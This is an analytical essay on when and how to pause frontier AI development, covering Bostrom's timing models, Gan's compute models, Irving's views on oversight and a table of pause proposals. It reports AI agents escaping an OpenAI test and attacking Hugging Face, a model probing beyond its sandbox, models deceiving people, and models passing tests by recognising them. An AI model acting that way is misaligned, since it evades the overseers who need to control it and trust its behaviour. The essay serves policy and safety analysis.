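### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

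So far a year of life in the year 3000 has counted for as much as one next year, but most people care more about the near future. If they discount each later year by 3%, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years of life today, while 40 more years are worth 18. The prize is then less than twice as good as what people already have, instead of 35 times as good. The limit for choosing a launch over never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The discount rate ρ also enters the stopping rule:

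p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + k)

A larger ρ lowers p*, so people should wait until the launch is safer.

The better life would be after a successful launch, the shorter the delay worth accepting, because people lose more with each year of waiting. But this effect is limited. Suppose people use the 3% discount rate, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, they should still wait about three and a half years, because the wait would raise their chance of living to enjoy it. When life after the launch would be better by a large enough margin, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life soon.

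Bostrom also allows that people may value a tenth century of life less than their next decade. He cites the finding that the value of a lifespan rises roughly as its length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85, and uses 0.74 in his main version. The table shows how each change affects two cases in which the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
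| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch ten times as good | Launch now | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, some risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The risk aversion in the last row is weak. With a power of 0.74, a person would accept a coin toss between dying now and having a little over two and a half times as much life ahead. Bostrom remarks that few people would take such a toss to double their remaining years, and many would surely refuse it at two and a half times too. More cautious people should wait longer than the table implies. Someone following the last row would still launch at a risk of about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

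Some people think that a life of about 70 years is complete and that more years add little. On this view, a successful launch is worth much less and the young have more reason to fear a launch, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that people value extra years less in old age because it usually brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up no more than a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. The study is good evidence that sick old people want to live, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value another year after living for centuries.

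In 2024, the economist Chad Jones reached a similar conclusion about risk aversion from a different starting point. In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, since a rich society that gains little from consuming more should risk little for it. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept far more risk, because people would have longer to enjoy what they have.

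### Why Bostrom would pause late

The calculation so far uses the same k for every year, but Bostrom thinks safety progress will speed up sharply once developers have AGI. Researchers will then be able to study the actual system instead of guessing what dangerous systems will be like. They can also test it in a closed environment and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects progress to slow down after researchers have made the easiest discoveries.

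Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives and 25% a year for the next full year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that for as long as people wait. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half, while another five years at 5% would remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk. A pause of 1.3 years is therefore best in a wide range of cases. For example, if AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause in his table is 1.3 years for every starting risk from 50% to 99%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is less than four months.

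This is the basis for his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly to AGI and then stop for a while before full deployment. In a version of the model where people can also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan is often to get there as soon as possible. In the same example, with a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to have AGI ten years early and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would carry a risk of about 26%, compared with 16% if people let the ten years pass first. People who hold the person-affecting view might accept the extra risk to get AGI sooner, but on the impersonal view that risk would far outweigh the benefit of an earlier launch.

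The result depends on the assumption that the burst of safety progress will happen, and Bostrom chose the size of that burst as an illustration rather than measuring it. It also depends on the assumption that a finished but unreleased system does no harm. The agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 are a reason to doubt this. If a system could cause a catastrophe from inside the laboratory, some of the risk that Bostrom assigns to the launch would come earlier, and rushing to AGI would be much less attractive.

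Progress in medicine could also change the best date. Suppose ordinary research, or the AI tools that Aguirre wants, cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years. Bostrom calculates that people could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they now face in ten. He thinks a much longer delay might make sense in that case. He considers such a breakthrough possible but unlikely to arrive just before AGI, because new treatments need long trials. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that he never estimates the probability of life extension without superintelligence. This is a serious gap because the surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment.

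If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping terrorists make viruses, pauses should be shorter. But in most cases, doubling the death rate after AGI arrives only modestly shortens the pause Bostrom finds best.

### Keeping an irreversible choice open

A pause can be valuable even if it makes AI no safer, as long as people learn something during it. Suppose the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe is either 2% or 40%, with equal probability, and a year of tests would show which. Let a successful launch be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a world that never launches 0.7. An immediate launch is worth the average of 0.98 and 0.60, which is 0.79. If people test first, they will launch when the risk is 2% and refuse when it is 40%. That plan is worth the average of 0.98 and 0.70, which is 0.84. The year of testing is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself reduces the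 value by less than 0.05.

Economists call this gain option value. It exists because a launch can't be undone, while people who wait to run the tests can still launch next year. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the broader problem of how to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms.

Bostrom adds tests to his own model. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to the risk at that moment. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years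 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another case, where AGI already exists, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, because people stop waiting for systems that are probably safe. Tests increase expected welfare in every case he considers.

Real tests may be less informative. A system that behaves well because it recognises a test would pass however dangerous it was. Tests are also useless if the people in charge intend to launch whatever the results, since the whole gain of 0.05 in the invented example above comes from being willing to refuse to launch.

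Waiting can also be irreversible if nobody ever lifts the pause, which Bostrom says could happen even without a formal ban. Like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute, people who are neither old nor sick may find a reason to delay each time the launch date arrives. By the time they are old, a younger group may be in charge with its own reasons to delay.

The basic model doesn't have this fault, because next year's calculation starts from a lower risk. One commenter suspects that it does, arguing that if the best wait is three years today, it will still be three years when people run the model again next year. In the worked example, though, the best wait is 9.5 years today and 8.5 years a year from now. It stays at 9.5 only if the risk hasn't fallen. That possibility is a good reason for a government to say in advance what level of risk it would accept,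 and to review its estimate of safety progress if the risk isn't coming down.

### Who and what the calculation leaves out

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter applied this to a hypothetical launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch would pass the first test. Almost everyone would think it monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should consider it better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, since the survivors could have children and rebuild.

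Bostrom replied that the test only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes in themselves. These are reasonable answers, but the commenter pointed out that the more careful models have a milder form of the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is 32%. If it would be wrong to kill nearly a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, a higher average life expectancy is not enough to justify taking a 32% chance of killing everyone for the same reward.

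The average also doesn't show who benefits. Another commenter imagines that only 3,000 billionaires get the longer lives, which would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours. Bostrom discusses how the best date differs between groups, but he assumes that a successful launch gives everyone the treatment. His models also leave out the possibility that a launch leaves people alive under a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks this is likely should favor a longer delay than his tables suggest, if the extra time would make it less likely.

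The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but he finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He thinks the decision to count only existing people lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it. He also complains that Bostrom counts people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but most people would probably not accept a 95% risk. The paper also does not address consent, and Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before any launch.

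Häggström is a little unfair when he says that some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. They do so only when waiting would not make the launch noticeably safer and people don't discount the future. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, in the same model it is best never to launch at that risk. But Häggström's complaint about presentation has some force. Bostrom says several times that he isn't recommending a policy, and he told commenters that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He regards it as one part of a more complicated view. Yet he also offers his slogan as a practical summary, and calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy applies only if nobody but existing people counts.

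Existing people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want their language, religion or country to continue. Even a person-affecting view can count these wishes, because people alive today hold them. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want safety for the young and the young want cures for the old. His argument leaves out any wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died.

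People disagree about how strong that wish is. As evidence that it is weak, a commenter who shares much of Bostrom's approach cites falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which most participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Critics answer that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people then lived happily until they died. Both could be right, since people may care about the distant future without being willing to give up much for it.

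Even modest concern for later generations makes the best delay much longer. A commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would do best to wait eight months before launching superintelligence, while the more generous people would wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from about 19% to 6%. The 112 years they give up is more than a whole life today, so the sacrifice is small only if they can count on the promised 1,400 years of life.

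### A limit on risk instead of a best date

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with two promises a regulator might make to the public. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a deadline limits how many months late AI may reach each level of capability. He bases the deadline on the fear that a rival will catch up, and his model leaves out the deaths that concern Bostrom. A ceiling can sound stricter than it is, because a limit of 1% a month allows a risk of about 11% over a year.

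In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. Danger comes both from using a powerful system and from building a stronger one. A pause stops only the danger from building, so systems already in use remain a risk during the pause. This is a useful correction to Bostrom's model, in which all the AI risk comes at launch.

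Gan's main example begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, a laboratory would take 18 months to get from there to AI that beats the top experts at almost everything, and the deadline adds 12 months. Without more safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take nearly three months, or a little over 17 months in total. That fits within the 30 months available, but the laboratory also needs computing power to build the system.

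His solution is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original path of development. This is less of a sacrifice than it seems, because the laboratory's supply of computing power quadruples every year. After a one-year wait, it can develop AI as fast as before with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and much of the rest can go to safety. In one version of the plan, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is more productive than this version assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start can be enough to keep both promises, and customers lose about 4%.

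The 75% and the productivity of safety research are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. They also imply very fast progress, since a one-year delay that cuts the risk from 75% to 8% removes about 89% of it. At that rate, Bostrom's basic formula gives a best waiting time of nearly two years, so even a calculation that counts only people alive today supports a longer delay than Gan's deadline allows.

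Bostrom and Gan therefore disagree less about how long to wait than their methods suggest. In both models, the answer depends on how much a year of waiting improves safety. In Gan's example, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, a regulator cannot keep both promises and would have to accept more danger than it had promised or let a rival catch up.

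## Whether the time gained would reduce the risk

If nobody did any useful work during a two-year pause, superintelligence would be as dangerous at the end as at the beginning, and about 124 million people would have died in the meantime. Supporters of a pause therefore have to say what people would do with the time. Their proposals range from fixing security holes for a few weeks to reflecting on morality for centuries.

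### Proposed uses of the time

Most supporters would start with research on alignment, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. It would also be hard to know when the research had succeeded, since a dangerous model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. As a check, one team could train a hidden goal into a model and see whether a second team can find it. If the second team succeeds nine times out of ten, its tools work well on models of that strength, but they may still fail on a smarter model that hides its goals better.

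Improving security would take less time. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, gets a finished system and can ignore both the developer's safety rules and the pause. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Even a short delay can therefore help, although the number of repairs isn't a measure of how many serious holes remain. A better test is to hire skilled hackers to try to steal the weights and see how far they get. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service would probably take years, because companies would have to vet staff and rebuild data centres as well as repair software.

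Passing laws takes even longer. Amodei (2026) says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in this time AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A one-year pause could therefore end before legislators passed the laws it was meant to give them time for, unless they had started earlier. But laws could reduce some dangers that alignment research can't, such as a coup by people whose AI does exactly what they want.

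New rules work only if inspectors can catch a company that breaks them. METR's investigation of Anthropic was an early trial of outside inspection, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. A regulator would need the legal power to see such information and act on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment in a year or two, however hard they work. They hope that a much longer halt would give scientists time to make people more intelligent, and that these people could take over the research. They might notice a fatal mistake in a plan before anyone tried it, which matters a great deal if there is no second try. But if the method works only on embryos, babies born in 2030 won't turn 25 until 2055. Treating adults might be faster, but thousands of genes affect intelligence, and nobody has shown that changing them in an adult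 brain would raise it.

Ordinary tests could show whether the enhanced researchers reasoned better, but not whether they could align a superintelligence. These researchers might also be better at building dangerous AI. In the worked example based on Bostrom's model, a wait of 25 years or more is too long for people alive today, even after the correction for real death rates. On the impersonal view, the recommended wait in the same example is 39 years, well over 25.

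In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes the longest use of the time, a "long reflection" in which humanity works out what a good future would be before it does anything irreversible. He guesses that this would be worth centuries. There's no obvious test of whether it has succeeded. If people who started with opposed moral views came to agree after free and open argument, that would be encouraging, but they could still be wrong.

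Centuries of reflection would also be dangerous in today's world. If the risk of a catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the chance of one over 300 years would be about 26%. Ord allows for this by placing the reflection after humanity has made itself safe. So his proposal supports a very long pause only if superintelligence would end reflection. An aligned superintelligence that left the large decisions to people could protect them while they thought, so the long reflection is a better argument for keeping human control than for waiting hundreds of years.

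### How fast safety is improving

Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, but experts can offer informed opinions. Geoffrey Irving's is among the more useful because he has worked on safety for two of the largest developers and for the British government. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the leading companies all have roughly the same plan. They train a model to have a good character, use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and monitor the results closely for bad behaviour.

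Irving explains the supervision with a story about Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he waited until enough of his opponents had left the chamber. An equally shrewd opponent would have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule. Similarly, if one AI tries to deceive its human supervisors, an equally clever rival AI could expose it. This works only if the rival's goals lead it to expose the deception and people can understand its explanation.

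Irving thinks the companies' plan could work but says nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" when models become better than their supervisors. He saw a small example of good behaviour failing to carry over around 2022, when he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow. Developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it wrote very racist poems.

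Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this since about 2018, when they both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving concedes that better models may be better at applying their training to new situations, and Sparrow was primitive by today's standards. He also has a reason to stress what the companies are missing, because his new nonprofit, Resolution, works on research that he thinks they neglect. But developers can try again if an experiment produces a weak model, and they may not get another chance if it produces a seriously misaligned superintelligence.

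Safety may be getting worse in one respect. If OpenAI's models keep getting harder to monitor, each new generation may undo some of the progress researchers made on the last. This slightly strengthens the case for a pause, because if capabilities stopped rising, monitoring would stop getting harder and researchers could catch up with the models they already have.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how much safety a laboratory could gain by devoting more computing power to it instead of more time. As in his earlier model, development takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Gan then moves some of the customers' share to safety research, especially in the early months, because safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that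 comes later. Every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, measured at the average level they would have received over the 18 months.

In this model, the extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. It removes nearly half the total hazard in both cases. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H), so H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The best plan Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better at the same cost to customers.

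This seriously challenges the assumption that safety requires delay. Governments could order companies to spend more on safety and let development continue. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible, and Gan's earlier plan, which starts with a year's wait, cut the chance from 75% to 8%, though customers gave up far more. He also finds that if capability research takes more than about 64% of a laboratory's computing power, slowing that research becomes the cheaper way to pay for safety. One leading laboratory's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that goes to capability research, companies should slow down as well as charge their customers.

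Gan describes his results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate of the real risk. The model is good for comparing ways to fund safety research, but it can't show that the research will work.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the time. Models couldn't yet deceive people effectively or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, an early pause wastes time that would be much more useful later.

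The incidents of 2026 partly support him. Until AI agents cooperated in an attack, researchers could only speculate about how hundreds of them might do it. Researchers can now study the messages the agents sent and test ways of preventing a repeat.

But safety research on very weak systems can produce methods that work on much stronger ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper that Amodei co-wrote, showed how to train an AI from people's judgements about which of two actions was better. The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later used the same basic method to turn language models into helpful chatbots.

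Irving's doubts about the phase shift are a different reason to disagree with Amodei. If superintelligence behaves differently from everything below human level, even the best models of 2026 may reveal little about it. Irving wants more mathematical work and small experiments that imitate the problem of supervising something smarter than the supervisor. A proof that one training method must fail could stop companies from relying on it, and researchers wouldn't need the newest model to find one.

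The record of theory is a reason for caution. People worked on mathematical theories of alignment for years before chatbots existed, and developers use little of that work. Irving replies that companies have neglected theory because tinkering has worked so well for them, and that AI can now do much of the labour, such as proposing conjectures, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs. If he's right, today's models are already useful tools for theory, even if they bear little resemblance to superintelligence.

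Whether a pause would reduce the risk depends on how people use the time. Legislators could have started on laws in 2023, and engineers on security, but researchers couldn't study deception in capable agents until such agents could deceive. Today's models can already deceive people and work together without permission, so Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 is much weaker now. Anyone who wants to wait for even better models needs to explain what researchers would learn from them that they can't learn from today's models.

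Irving mentions that more time could also let companies use some safe training methods that might be 2 to 10 times slower than the usual ones. A company in a close race would probably refuse to use them, but it could use them during even a temporary pause.

### What METR's finding implies for waiting until later

Bostrom's plan to move quickly to AGI and then pause requires governments to recognise the right moment and act in time. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests governments may have less time than they expect.

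Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. The Indian Express reports that the models behind it are unreleased ones that Anthropic built over the previous six months. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. A government that waits until the danger is obvious in public products will therefore act late.

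In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa had used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024 to try to estimate the speed-up in research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula implies that producing eight times as much code multiplies their total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up the less important code. But Kwa assumes that each line is as useful as before, and AI can easily produce more code than anyone needs. Some of his colleagues disagree with him. His result is compatible with METR's lower one, because better models require computing power as well as researchers' work.

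METR saw no evidence of a serious shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It admits that its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. It is naive because one year of faster progress at one company is very little to extrapolate from.

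Slow institutions will struggle to keep up with AI even if progress does not accelerate further. Suppose a law takes three years to pass. At twice the earlier speed, companies make what used to be six years' worth of progress in that time. If the speed doubled again at the start of the process, they would make twelve years' worth. To leave the same margin for error, legislators would have to start work on the law when AI was much less capable.

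AI could speed up safety research as much as capability research, in which case acceleration wouldn't leave safety further behind. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and much of alignment is hard to specify. It is harder to check whether a model has the right goals than whether code runs faster. If AI doubled the pace of capability research but raised the pace of safety research by only half, then by the time any given capability arrived, safety researchers would have done only 75% of the work they would have done without the speedup. AI might speed up mathematical theory more than this, because a computer can check a proof.

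Current proposals differ in how much time they would gain. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that the dangerous part of AI development takes six more generations of models. The waits would then add up to 84 days, which is enough for some security repairs but very little else on the list. Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the extra year or two he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

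### Overhang

Time can also make the end of a pause more dangerous. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years but allow everything else. Suppose also, for illustration, that each year companies obtain 2.5 times as much usable computing power and researchers discover methods that need only a third as much of it for the same result. Effective compute, the product of the two improvements, then grows 7.5-fold a year. When the pause ends, it is about 56 times what it was at the start.

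Without the halt, developers would have reached the same point gradually. If they released a model every six months, each would have had about 2.7 times the effective compute of the one before, and people would have had half a year to find its faults. After the halt, a developer could make the whole jump in a single model. If people learn to prevent large failures mainly from small ones, they would have lost several chances to learn.

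Supporters of a pause can reply that it can limit how many chips companies acquire and how much research they do, as well as their training runs. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over the two years if governments stopped the growth in chips, or cut the yearly gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 1.5-fold.

| What governments limit | Growth in chips per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Jump after two years |
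|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 56-fold |
| Training runs and research | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 14-fold |
| Training runs and chips | None | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Training runs, chips and research | None | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

With all three limits, the jump is smaller than the usual one between two models released six months apart. So the reply's arithmetic is correct, but much depends on whether governments can limit research in practice.

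Recent progress suggests that research matters at least as much as the size of training runs. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in less than a year. It says such improvements came largely without larger training runs. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the length of tasks that AI can complete, argues that companies can find new methods that raise capabilities with a small part of their total training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which also fits this view.

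This evidence weakens the case for a halt that covers only large training runs, partly for reasons other than overhang. If developers can use their discoveries in smaller runs, AI keeps getting more capable during the halt, so the halt provides less safety. The jump in capability when the halt ends is also smaller, because overhang comes only from improvements that developers couldn't use until then.

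Limiting chips would also slow research, since experiments need computing power, but perhaps not by much. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power available. On that assumption, halving computing power slows research by only 29%, and cutting it by 90% still leaves almost a third of the original pace. Ideas are also harder to count and secure than chips. McCandlish says Anthropic kept the causes of its acceleration out of METR's public report partly because they could give other developers a roadmap. A company might discover such methods during a pause even if it obeyed every limit on hardware.

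No government has tried to halt AI development on this scale, so nobody knows how large the overhang would be. The halt might also reduce the overhang in ways the example leaves out. Researchers often can't tell whether a new method works in a large model until they train one, so some of the supposed 3-fold gains might be worthless.

Irving isn't very worried that a stop to training would hold back the economy, because people have barely begun to learn what present models can do. He expects them to keep finding better uses even after ten years without a new model. But more use takes more chips, so the stricter chip limits that shrink the overhang would also restrict some of the benefits people could get during the pause.

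## What a pause would stop, when it would start and what would end it

A "pause" can mean a ban on training larger models until the government passes a safety law, which might take years, or a company's decision to keep its newest model from its own researchers for two weeks, which customers would never notice. Anyone who designs a pause has to choose what it stops, what triggers it, how long it lasts and what ends it.

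### Proposals since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted developers to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies didn't stop quickly. No leading company stopped, and no government intervened. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept training new models. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

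The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence rather than a pause. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The ban would not cover ordinary AI.

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for the tools to slow down, because society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signatory, Dean Ball, says he has in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is now. A month before the letter, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same conditions, as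 Fortune (2026) reports.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, either in one country or worldwide. Mowshowitz likes two of its options. One would require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The other would require them to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. The group's international proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

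Amodei wants slower progress but not a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. When he first called for pacing in September, he wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. In November he proposed a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing with audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. He wants the law to be a minimum that individual states can exceed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

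OpenAI proposes a series of capability thresholds. Developers could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Proposal | What stops | What triggers it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing further, since it would start at once | At least six months | No stated test, though signatories wanted audited safety rules by then |
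| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing further | No fixed length | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet, but governments would build tools for slowing automated AI development | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Development above a chosen level of capability | Reaching that level | Depends on the option (Plan A aims for 2040) | In one option, an adequate safety case |
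| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve future models, while training continues | Completion of a significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days for each such model | The wait runs out, unless an agency extends it |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past an agreed threshold | Perplexity and other tests | As long as the safeguards take | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor models |

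### What should stop

If nobody trains a dangerous system, nobody can steal it, misuse it or lose control of it. Large training runs are also fairly easy to find, because they need many thousands of specialised chips. But training has more than one stage. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Developers then improve it in other ways, such as reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

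A halt that covered only pretraining could miss most of the danger, because models would keep getting noticeably better while it was in force. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models still became far more capable, so nearly all the progress at OpenAI must have come from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step. The scores may be slightly off because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during those years, but a small error would not change the conclusion.

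Stopping deployment instead would protect the public from misuse and let researchers keep studying the newest models, but it would not prevent accidents inside the companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an OpenAI test, and OpenAI says that another of its models often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to work in. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, so outsiders might believe that progress had stopped while it continued inside the company.

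Amodei's waiting period targets AI that does AI research, the main reason to fear a sudden acceleration. It would affect the public least, since doctors and accountants could keep using the newest models. But it is hard to say which work counts as AI research. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum from mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its own successor without human help. Safety research can also make models more capable, as the 2017 work on learning from human judgements did. If companies could label such work as safety research, capabilities might keep rising at the old rate while every company reported obeying the rule.

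Fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence is a reason to stop every stage of training. Someone who mainly fears that change will become too fast for institutions to keep up with has less reason to go that far, and could start with a pause on AI research.

### What should trigger it

An immediate stop needs no trigger, so nobody has to argue about measurements. But if it comes too early, researchers have little to study, which is Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter. The other proposals wait for a warning sign.

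Computing power is the easiest sign to check, because a regulator can work out how much a training run will use before it begins. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a limit that seems strict one year may be loose the next. Tests of what a model can do are more direct. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability levels in advance. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it.

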